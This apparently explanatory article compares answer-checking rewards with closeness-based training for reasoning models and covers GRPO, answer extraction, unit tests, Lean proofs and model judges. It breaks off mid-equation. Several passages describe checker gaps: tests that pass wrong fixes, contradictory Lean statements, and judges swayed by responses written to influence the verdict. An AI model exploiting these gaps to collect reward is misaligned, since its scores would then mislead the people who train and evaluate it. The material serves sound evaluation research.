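# Why rewarding a reasoning model's final answer is harder than rewarding closeness to a reference

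## What do the two kinds of reward measure?

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one and appends it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and solve problems. Most of that later training depends on a score, which is a number calculated from a piece of text that determines how the model's probabilities change.

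Some scores measure how close a text is to an existing example, while others record only whether a model's final answer is right. People often claim that scoring the answer is harder than scoring closeness, especially for reasoning models. Whether this is true depends on what each score measures, and it is easy to mistake the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for one that scores closeness.

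A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and developers often hide it from the user. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook, Nathan Lambert gives the example of asking DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, for a short poem about a goldfish. The model writes several paragraphs about bowls, fins and rhyme schemes before it writes the poem.

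Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π. For a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible output y a probability π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given x and the tokens before it. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training.

### Imitating a transcript

The simplest way to shape a model's replies is to supply examples. A person, or a stronger model, writes a complete output for a prompt. This is a reference transcript, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the policy gives to each of its tokens. Training pushes down this quantity:

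loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t of the transcript

A term is zero when the model gave the transcript's next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The textbook *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) notes that an average loss of 2.3 per token corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. The sum usually covers only the response. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to produce replies rather than predict users' questions.

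During this process, the training program takes an existing text and computes the probability the policy assigns to each token, while the policy generates no text. The program can do this for any text, without a judge. Minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the policy and the distribution that produced the transcripts, so the loss measures closeness to a reference in the full sense.

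Closeness to a reference is only a rough measure of quality, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that the loss doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, and that it pulls the model towards every human demonstration, including the poor ones. Measures of overlap between finished texts have a similar weakness. ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, counts how many short word sequences from a reference summary appear in the generated one. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgements of 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE scores hardly identified the ones people liked.

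### Scoring what the model writes itself

Reinforcement learning works on the policy's own outputs. The training program samples several rollouts for a prompt, obtains a score for each, and adjusts the policy so that the tokens of high-scoring rollouts become more probable and those of low-scoring ones less so. Then it samples again from the changed policy. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the rollout's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the average for the same prompt. (GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek R1, takes that average over a group of rollouts.)

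The score in this loop can come from different sources. In RLHF, it comes from a reward model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a checker, a program or model that decides whether the answer is right. Lambert notes in *Lecture 5* of his course on the subject that the algorithms are otherwise the same.

### How RLHF arrives at a score

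RLHF for language models took its familiar form at OpenAI between 2019 and 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that produced the InstructGPT models. The recipe is now outdated as engineering, but the paper is still the clearest statement of the method.

Contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to those pairs. In the last stage, the policy generated its own responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored those responses.

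Fitting the reward model means turning "this one is better" into a number. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which every item has a hidden strength and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

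If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An output that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the collected pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen output one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

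Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Both OpenAI teams shifted the scale so that the human-written examples averaged zero, and an output can score higher than those examples. The reward model also learns to predict human judgements that are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The policy does not then simply chase the highest score. It maximises

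average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of the model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over outputs that the current policy generates. If the policy gives an output 150 times the probability that the frozen copy gives it, the difference of logarithms is about 5, and with β at 0.1 the penalty on that output is about half a point of reward. People in the field call this "KL distance", but Lambert acknowledges in *Q&A 2* that the term is loose, because the divergence from A to B differs from the divergence from B to A.

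Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring when it might otherwise collapse onto one kind of output. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since a learned score means little for text unlike its training data.

Some algebra shows how the two terms share the work. The policy that maximises the objective gives each output a probability proportional to

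π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If β is 0.5 and one output scores a point higher than another, the odds of the first over the second are about 7.4 times what they were under the reference policy. A large β keeps the odds close to the reference policy's, while a small β makes them depend almost entirely on the reward.

β is now often tiny or zero, particularly when a checker supplies the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the 2026 recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit the penalty.

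### Three things called a reference

Much of the confusion about closeness comes from one word with three uses.

| Term | What it is | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference transcript | A complete example output | Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each of its tokens |
| Reference answer | The known correct answer to a task, without the reasoning that leads to it | A checker compares the model's final answer with it |
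| Reference policy | A frozen earlier copy of the model | The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from it |

Supervised fine-tuning rewards closeness to transcripts, as do forms of distillation in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Standard RLHF instead rewards predicted preference and penalises distance from the reference policy. Its reward model takes in a prompt and a response, and scores the response without comparing it to an example of a good one. For most prompts in the last stage, no such example exists.

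Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the original posters' summaries as references. People preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated the references, they did so 43% of the time. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage. With length controlled, people still preferred the summaries of a larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the references about 65% of the time. A score for closeness to the reference could not have shown that people preferred a model's summaries to the references, because the reference itself would get the highest score.

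There are two understandable reasons for the mix-up, and one is the KL penalty. KL divergence compares probabilities, but *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, introduces it as a common strategy for "measuring the textual difference", which makes it sound like a comparison of two pieces of writing. A response can share almost no phrases with anything the frozen copy has produced and incur only a small penalty, as long as the frozen copy assigns it a high enough probability.

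The other reason is that, as Lambert shows, maximising the whole RLHF objective, including the penalty, is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the policy and the ideal policy given by the formula above. RLHF therefore does amount to closeness to something, but the reward defines that ideal policy, and nobody has a stock of its outputs to imitate. Calling this closeness to a reference restates the reward and doesn't solve the problem of obtaining a reward.

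### Opportunity cost and the primes below 20

Lambert compares two prompts, one of which asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. A good reply might define it as the value of the best alternative given up, and mention the wages lost by someone who studies for an hour instead of working. Another might begin with a farmer's field and be just as good. There is no answer key, so someone has to judge each reply's clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. A reward model can score such replies because it was trained on many comparisons between replies.

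The other prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77. The model puts its answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and a short program extracts it. The reward is 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise.

On the same sum, a measure of textual overlap would reward similarity to a reference transcript. If that transcript adds the primes in order and ends with 77, a response that copies it word for word but ends with 78 would score almost perfectly. A response that pairs 3 with 17, 7 with 13 and 11 with 19, then adds the leftover 2 and 5, would score badly even though it also reaches 77. The checker scores only the final answer, so it gets both cases right. It would also give full marks to a response that reached 77 through two errors that happened to cancel.

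This kind of reward doesn't always need a reference answer. Programming tasks have many correct solutions, and a checker can run the submitted code on known inputs and inspect the results. Lambert, who worked on the 2024 project that coined the name RLVR, recalls that the team first planned to call it reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. They chose "verifiable" because it also covers tasks that have a test but no single right answer.

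Lambert describes the clean distinction between the two kinds of prompt as a teaching device that is rare in real training. In the final reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score general requests, though it included the general requests only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs judged by another language model, so the preferences it learned only approximated human ones. It scored only the output after the chain of thought, so checkers are not the only rewards that ignore the reasoning. The two rewards in that system differ in whether they score the visible text on correctness or on whether a judge would prefer it.

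### What "harder" could mean

A reward for the final answer may be harder to compute than the log-loss of a transcript, which can be computed for any text in one pass through the model. A checker has to find the final answer, recognise it in unfamiliar notation, and have something to test it against. For the opportunity cost prompt, a checker may not be able to give a verdict at all.

A reward can be harder to trust because a high score is weak evidence that the model did the task. How much to trust it depends on the errors in the score and on what a policy does once training pushes it towards them. Imitation is not especially reliable in this sense, because its loss treats a false fact and a harmless synonym alike.

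A reward may also be harder to learn from. A transcript of 500 tokens gives the policy 500 separate corrections. A rollout for DeepSeek R1 could run to 32,768 tokens, but a checker gives it only one score, which doesn't show which tokens earned it. RLHF has nearly the same problem, since its reward model also scores the whole response and only the KL penalty varies from token to token.

A reward can be easy to check but give little information about where the model went wrong. If a prompt asks for the sum of some primes, the reward takes one line of code and is hard to game, but a score of 0 doesn't show whether the model left out 2, counted 1 as a prime, or made a mistake in the last addition.

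## How is a reward computed from an answer that follows hidden reasoning?

Suppose a training run includes the prompt about the primes below 20. Each step of the run generates rollouts, verifies them, and updates the policy, following the cycle outlined in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training software.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR and applied the method to about 30,000 prompts, which were school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI used similar rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model related to R1 that was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data,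 code and training logs for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI.

### The prompt and the rollouts

The training program first puts the question into a template. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template describes an assistant that reasons before it answers, and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek-AI placed no demands on the content of the reasoning because it wanted to see how that would develop during training. But when Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on their base model, simple prompts worked much better than templates with thinking tags, because the model's earlier training data lacked most special formatting.

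*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that a chain of thought is ordinary text that a model has learned to write in a separate place. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, one special token opens an "analysis" channel and another opens a "final" channel. A parser sends the two channels to separate streams, so the software around the model can hide the reasoning from the user. The training program still has all of the text.

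The policy then generates a group of outputs, called rollouts, for each question. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per training step. Because sampling is random, rollouts for the same question can differ in their reasoning and final answers.

Generating the rollouts takes most of the time because a model produces tokens one after another. In a representative Olmo 3 run, a step lasted about 1,000 seconds, of which the training computation took only 125. Rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens. To keep the machines busy, the team loaded new weights onto them in the middle of generation, so the end of a rollout could come from a slightly newer policy than its beginning.

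### Finding the answer and checking it

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the primes question. Two have 77 in the box. Three have 78 because they count 1 as a prime, two have 75 because they leave out 2, and one has 86 because it counts 9.

A program has to find those numbers. Lambert notes that a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, can extract whatever is in the box. Other recipes look for a phrase such as "The answer is:" or a row of hash signs. For school word problems, the Tülu 3 program took the last number in the response. This works well unless another number follows the answer. If a response ends with "77, the sum of 8 primes", the program extracts 8 instead of 77.

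Answers to competition problems were harder to extract, because they can be formulas and the models often didn't follow the requested format. The Tülu 3 program therefore used three methods: it looked for a standard answer format, for the last answer in brackets, and for the text between the last two dollar signs, which mark off formulas in mathematical typesetting. In the team's evaluations, this sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points compared with the standard format alone, because the program found correct answers it would otherwise have missed.

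The checker then normalises the answer, removing differences that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in these programs, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but wouldn't match if compared character by character. Olmo 3's checker returned 1 if the answers matched and 0 if they didn't. It used SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to compare them as mathematics, though checkers of this kind still make mistakes.

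*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) defines the reward as r(o, a), where o is the model's output and a is the reference answer. The formula takes the whole output, but in practice the reward depends only on the part that the program extracts.

### Programs, constraints and proofs

For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker tests whether inputs of 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. A solution that passes only the first two tests receives 0 if the recipe requires every test to pass, or two thirds of a point if the recipe gives partial credit. Ettinger and colleagues experimented with both schemes.

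*Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, written by the person who led this part of the work, explains that supervised fine-tuning used problems paired with Python solutions, while reinforcement learning used problems paired with test cases. Good tests can be hard to find, so for several datasets the team had language models rewrite the problem, write a solution and write the tests. The team then ran the tests on the solution, kept the problem if more than 80% passed, and deleted the tests that failed.

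Small programs can also check whether a response follows instructions, such as a limit on its length. Olmo 3's prompts contained up to five such constraints, and a response had to satisfy all of them to receive 1. (For general conversation, the recipe used another language model as a judge, which gave scores between 0 and 1.)

Proof checkers examine much more of the answer. In Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, the final answer is the entire proof, and the checker confirms every step. It does not check any informal reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistranslates the original problem into Lean, a valid proof may solve the wrong problem.

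### Format rewards and unfinished rollouts

Some recipes also reward the layout of the response, because a program has to find the final answer before it can check it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. If each is worth one point, a correctly formatted response scores 1 if its answer is wrong and 2 if it is right. The format reward has an effect only while some rollouts break the format, because training compares rollouts with one another and a point they all receive doesn't change the comparison.

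DeepSeek-R1 had another reward of this type, a score equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. DeepSeek-AI added it because R1-Zero had sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The score depends on the reasoning but doesn't test whether the reasoning is correct. The reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people found the result easier to read.

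When the reward stays at zero, the model may be failing to solve the problems, or it may be solving them while the program misses the answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises developers in this situation to check the variation within groups, the answer extractor and the format reward first.

Every rollout also has a maximum length, and some reach it before they give an answer. A program that looks for a box then finds none, and the reward is 0 unless there is a special rule. A program that takes the last number may instead take one from the middle of the working. Tülu 3 gave 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and -10 for a response that didn't finish.

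Penalizing unfinished rollouts may punish sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe the penalty as a source of noise in the reward. Developers can instead leave unfinished rollouts out of the update. The survey found that this helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. Ettinger and colleagues tried it for Olmo 3 and saw no consistent improvement. DeepSeek-AI raised the limit for R1-Zero from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

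### From rewards to advantages

The eight rollouts for the primes question now have rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns each of them into an advantage. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the advantage of rollout i in a group of G is

Aᵢ = [rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)] / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The mean here is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

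√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If a correct answer were worth 10 points instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger and the advantages would stay the same.

If a share p of the rollouts in a group is right, the formula gives each right rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer result always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude.

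| Right rollouts out of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | The same without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 and −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 |

Olmo 3's training used the undivided version in the last column. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages for a question that the policy gets right half the time, and roughly triples them for one that it gets right once in eight attempts. Ettinger and colleagues regarded this uneven scaling as an unwanted bias towards questions that were too hard or too easy. In either version, the policy learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all have the same reward, and Olmo 3's training discarded such groups.

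Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which doesn't need a group. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. DeepSeek-AI objected that the value model takes a lot of memory and computation because it is usually about as large as the policy, and that predicting the outcome from a half-written solution is inherently difficult. GRPO avoids the second network but gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

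### How the update reaches the reasoning

The last stage of the step changes the model. For every token in a rollout, the training program calculates a ratio ρ, which is the token's probability under the policy as it now stands divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. In Olmo 3, leaving aside a correction for small differences between the writing and training software, each token adds this term to the quantity that training maximises:

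min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A]

A is the rollout's advantage, whose sign determines whether the token becomes more or less probable, and "clip" keeps the ratio within the two limits. The limits stop a single batch of rollouts from changing a probability too much. If ε_high is 0.2 and the policy originally gave a token a probability of 0.10, a positive advantage stops raising the probability once it reaches 0.12. DeepSeek-AI used a much looser limit, an ε of 10, in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. It found that low values removed the learning signal for many tokens, while high values could make training unstable.

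The checker checks only the two digits in the box, but the update applies to the entire rollout. In the two rollouts that reached 77, every reasoning token has an advantage of +1.73. In the three that reached 78, every token has an advantage of −0.58, including those in additions the model did correctly after wrongly counting 1 as a prime.

The chain of thought counts towards the probability of the whole output, so training makes it more or less likely, along with the answer. This is necessary for the reward to improve the reasoning. By the time the model writes in the box, its earlier working has largely determined which number will follow. Changing only the last two digits would do little for the next question, whereas changing how the model lists primes might help.

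Developers also have to decide how to combine rollouts of different lengths. If the training program averages over each rollout separately, each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly. Olmo 3's program instead divided by the total number of tokens in the batch, so that each token counted equally. After the update, the cycle begins again with new questions. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, which covered its set of questions 1.6 times.

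### Why there is usually no transcript to imitate

If developers had a good chain of thought for each question, they could use supervised fine-tuning and avoid much of this procedure, but for most questions nobody has written one. Rewarding closeness to a single chain of thought would also penalise other valid reasoning, as in the example of the two ways of adding the primes.

Many mathematics problems have written solutions, but these normally leave out the approaches that the author tried and abandoned. DeepSeek-AI argued that human solutions often omit reflection and verification, and that a model trained to copy them would be limited by what people had written. For this reason, it trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning.

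One of R1-Zero's outputs includes the kind of rechecking a textbook would omit. Asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squares both sides twice and reaches an equation in x⁴. It then writes "Wait, wait" and returns to the original equation to check its steps. DeepSeek-AI reported that the word "wait" suddenly became more common at one point in training, although no one had supplied examples of such behaviour at that stage. The model had probably seen something similar in pre-training, since that data included a large amount of mathematical reasoning, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

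Other reasoning models can supply the transcripts that people don't write. DeepSeek-AI trained R1 on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3 Think learned from a large collection of model-written chains of thought. This approach requires access to a model that already reasons well, and Ronacher notes that the companies behind closed models usually hide the full text of their models' reasoning.

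Further training on a stronger model's transcripts can make a model worse. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on transcripts from Qwen3 32B, a larger reasoning model. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on their tests, but the extra training lowered the Olmo model's average from 70.3 to 64.5. The team suspected that the new transcripts were worse than the ones the Olmo model had already been trained on.

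## Why is checking an answer harder than measuring closeness?

A closeness score needs only two texts and a formula. Jaccard similarity, one of the simplest, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. If the reference is "The sum is 77", the response "The sum is 78" shares three of five words and scores 0.6. The response "77" shares one of four and scores 0.25. The wrong answer scores higher, but the formula has worked as defined. It would work just as well on two poems or two legal opinions. The score also changes gradually, since each extra shared word moves it a little.

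Whether an answer is correct depends on something outside the text of the answer and the reference. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77, so 78 is wrong, just as 5,000 is, even though 78 is within 1.3% of the correct value. The expressions 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²) look quite different but are equal, at about −0.0313. Changing one character in the first expression, the minus sign to a plus, makes it wrong, with a value of about 0.302.

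To check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, a checker has to rearrange one into the other or calculate both values. Neither method shows whether a Python function works or a diagnosis is right, so each kind of task needs its own test.

A checking program written for a single problem can be accurate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers removed a hypothesis from each theorem, asked a model to find counterexamples, and used a separate program for each theorem to check the answers. One of the researchers judged 177 of the model's attempts by hand and agreed with the programs on 173. But this requires a new program for every theorem. Training runs use thousands of questions, so developers usually rely on one general checker for a whole class of tasks.

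A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Which error is more common depends largely on how the checker works.

### Answer-matching rules

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer often reject right answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs on questions from four mathematics datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference answer or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

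The team measured precision, the share of accepted responses that were right, and recall, the share of right responses that the program accepted. On mathematics problems answered by a strong reasoning model, all three programs had a precision of at least 0.99. Their average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, so on average they rejected 7% to 14% of right responses. Recall was far lower on a fifth dataset, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

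| Recall of each program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Verl's program mostly compares text, while the other two also interpret mathematical notation. Even so, rules of this kind rejected an answer of 45° because the reference was π/4. These answers are equal only because the question asks for an angle, and the programs don't use the question. Developers could add a rule for angles, but they would then need others for units of time, sets, and every other way of writing an answer.

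In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. A widely used checker rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. The team then showed these to two language models and counted a response as right only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were right. The team reviewed 200 of them by hand and found one mistake.

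This figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses as the paper's abstract says. The model wrote about a million responses, so the checker wrongly rejected fewer than a tenth of them, roughly in line with the recall Huang and colleagues measured. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as writing an interval as a pair of inequalities.

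Both studies relied on language models to decide which answers were right. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. The audit covered four checker configurations and 307,420 verdicts. The configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites within their intended scope.

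The two lowest figures came from the same software library with different settings, and those two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With the default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, the checker could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions as the audit, so the percentages aren't error rates for real responses. But many of the failures have little to do with difficult mathematics and would be easy to fix.

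Xin also found false positives. One configuration in effect measures closeness, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than about 0.01%. This tolerance is useful when a model gives 3.1416 for π, but the answer to a counting problem has to be exact. The configuration rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more.

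### Unit tests

Tests for computer programs tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program can be right on every input in the test suite and wrong on others. Suppose a function is meant to return the largest number in a list. It starts from 0 and replaces that value whenever it finds a larger one. It returns 9 for the list 4, 9, 2, but for −5, −2 it returns 0 instead of −2. A test suite without an all-negative list would accept it.

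HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 Python problems, had many gaps like this. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes how researchers generated more test inputs, partly with language models, and found many wrong programs that had passed the original tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that they added about 764 tests per problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the larger suite lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

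Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. The original tests for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. When researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended suite, only about half were wrong.

The problem is greater for large software projects, where a few tests can't check everything a change might affect. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. The search was looking for gaps in the tests, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model would submit a wrong fix that passed. Language models also wrote tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of these repairs wrongly rejected the reference fix.

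### Formal proofs

Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can have bugs that let it accept a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in stable versions up to 4.33.1. More often, though, the error is in the formal statement, which doesn't match the original problem.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports many such mismatches in five sets of problems used to test theorem-proving models. Some came from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who writes "for all natural numbers n" when the problem says "for all positive integers n" adds the case n = 0, where the claim may be false. One translation contained contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could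 prove the statement without doing the mathematics.

The team's automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of them came with a machine-checked certificate of a defect. The totals don't show what share of the problems are faulty, because they count several versions of the same problem sets separately and many of the other findings are only warnings.

A faulty statement can make a problem harder or easier. The team corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two models had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterward one solved three and the other solved two. When a translation leaves out part of what a problem asks for, the statement becomes easier to prove, and a model can get credit for work it hasn't done.

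In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. In the discussion thread started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's later explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it solved a weaker problem than the one Erdős had intended.

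Checking a translation means deciding whether two statements have the same meaning, and people find this difficult too. In *Fyan* (2026), a study of translating mathematical documents into Lean, a model judge approved a statement that a misplaced symbol had made false. In another case, human experts accepted a translation because they read in an assumption that the source textbook makes throughout but that wasn't in the statement itself.

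### Language models as judges

A language model can compare answers without a separate rule for every notation. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) prompts its judge model to accept equivalent forms, such as x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1), but to mark any mismatch in a number or sign as wrong.

This flexibility helps catch correct answers that rules miss. Huang and colleagues gave several judges only the responses that the Hugging Face program had rejected. The best judge accepted 86% of the correct answers in that group, and about 90% of the responses it accepted were correct. Using a judge this way raised overall recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98% in most of the team's math tests.

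Judges are less reliable on their own and often accept too readily. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |

The judge accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones. Not every model errs towards accepting answers, however. In another cited study, a reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

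Huang and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no real answer and were empty, meaningless or written to influence the verdict. Many judges accepted some of them. Judges that write an explanation before giving a verdict were generally the most vulnerable. The team suggested that irrelevant text can steer the explanation and therefore the verdict. Models trained to return a verdict directly were much more robust.

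A good reference answer makes checking easier. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, had two large models judge responses against answers written for examinations and teaching. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for a mixture of college subjects. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

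### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect comparison rewards a model for reproducing the mistake and gives it no reward for solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions contained errors. A study they cite found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks where models turn questions into database queries. Gupta and Joshi also tried to collect wrong answers from a model, but 16.4% of the answers they collected were right. The reference answers had been incomplete, or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

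Such mistakes can be hard to notice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem about the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u standing for y − 2x, the source gave the general solution as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

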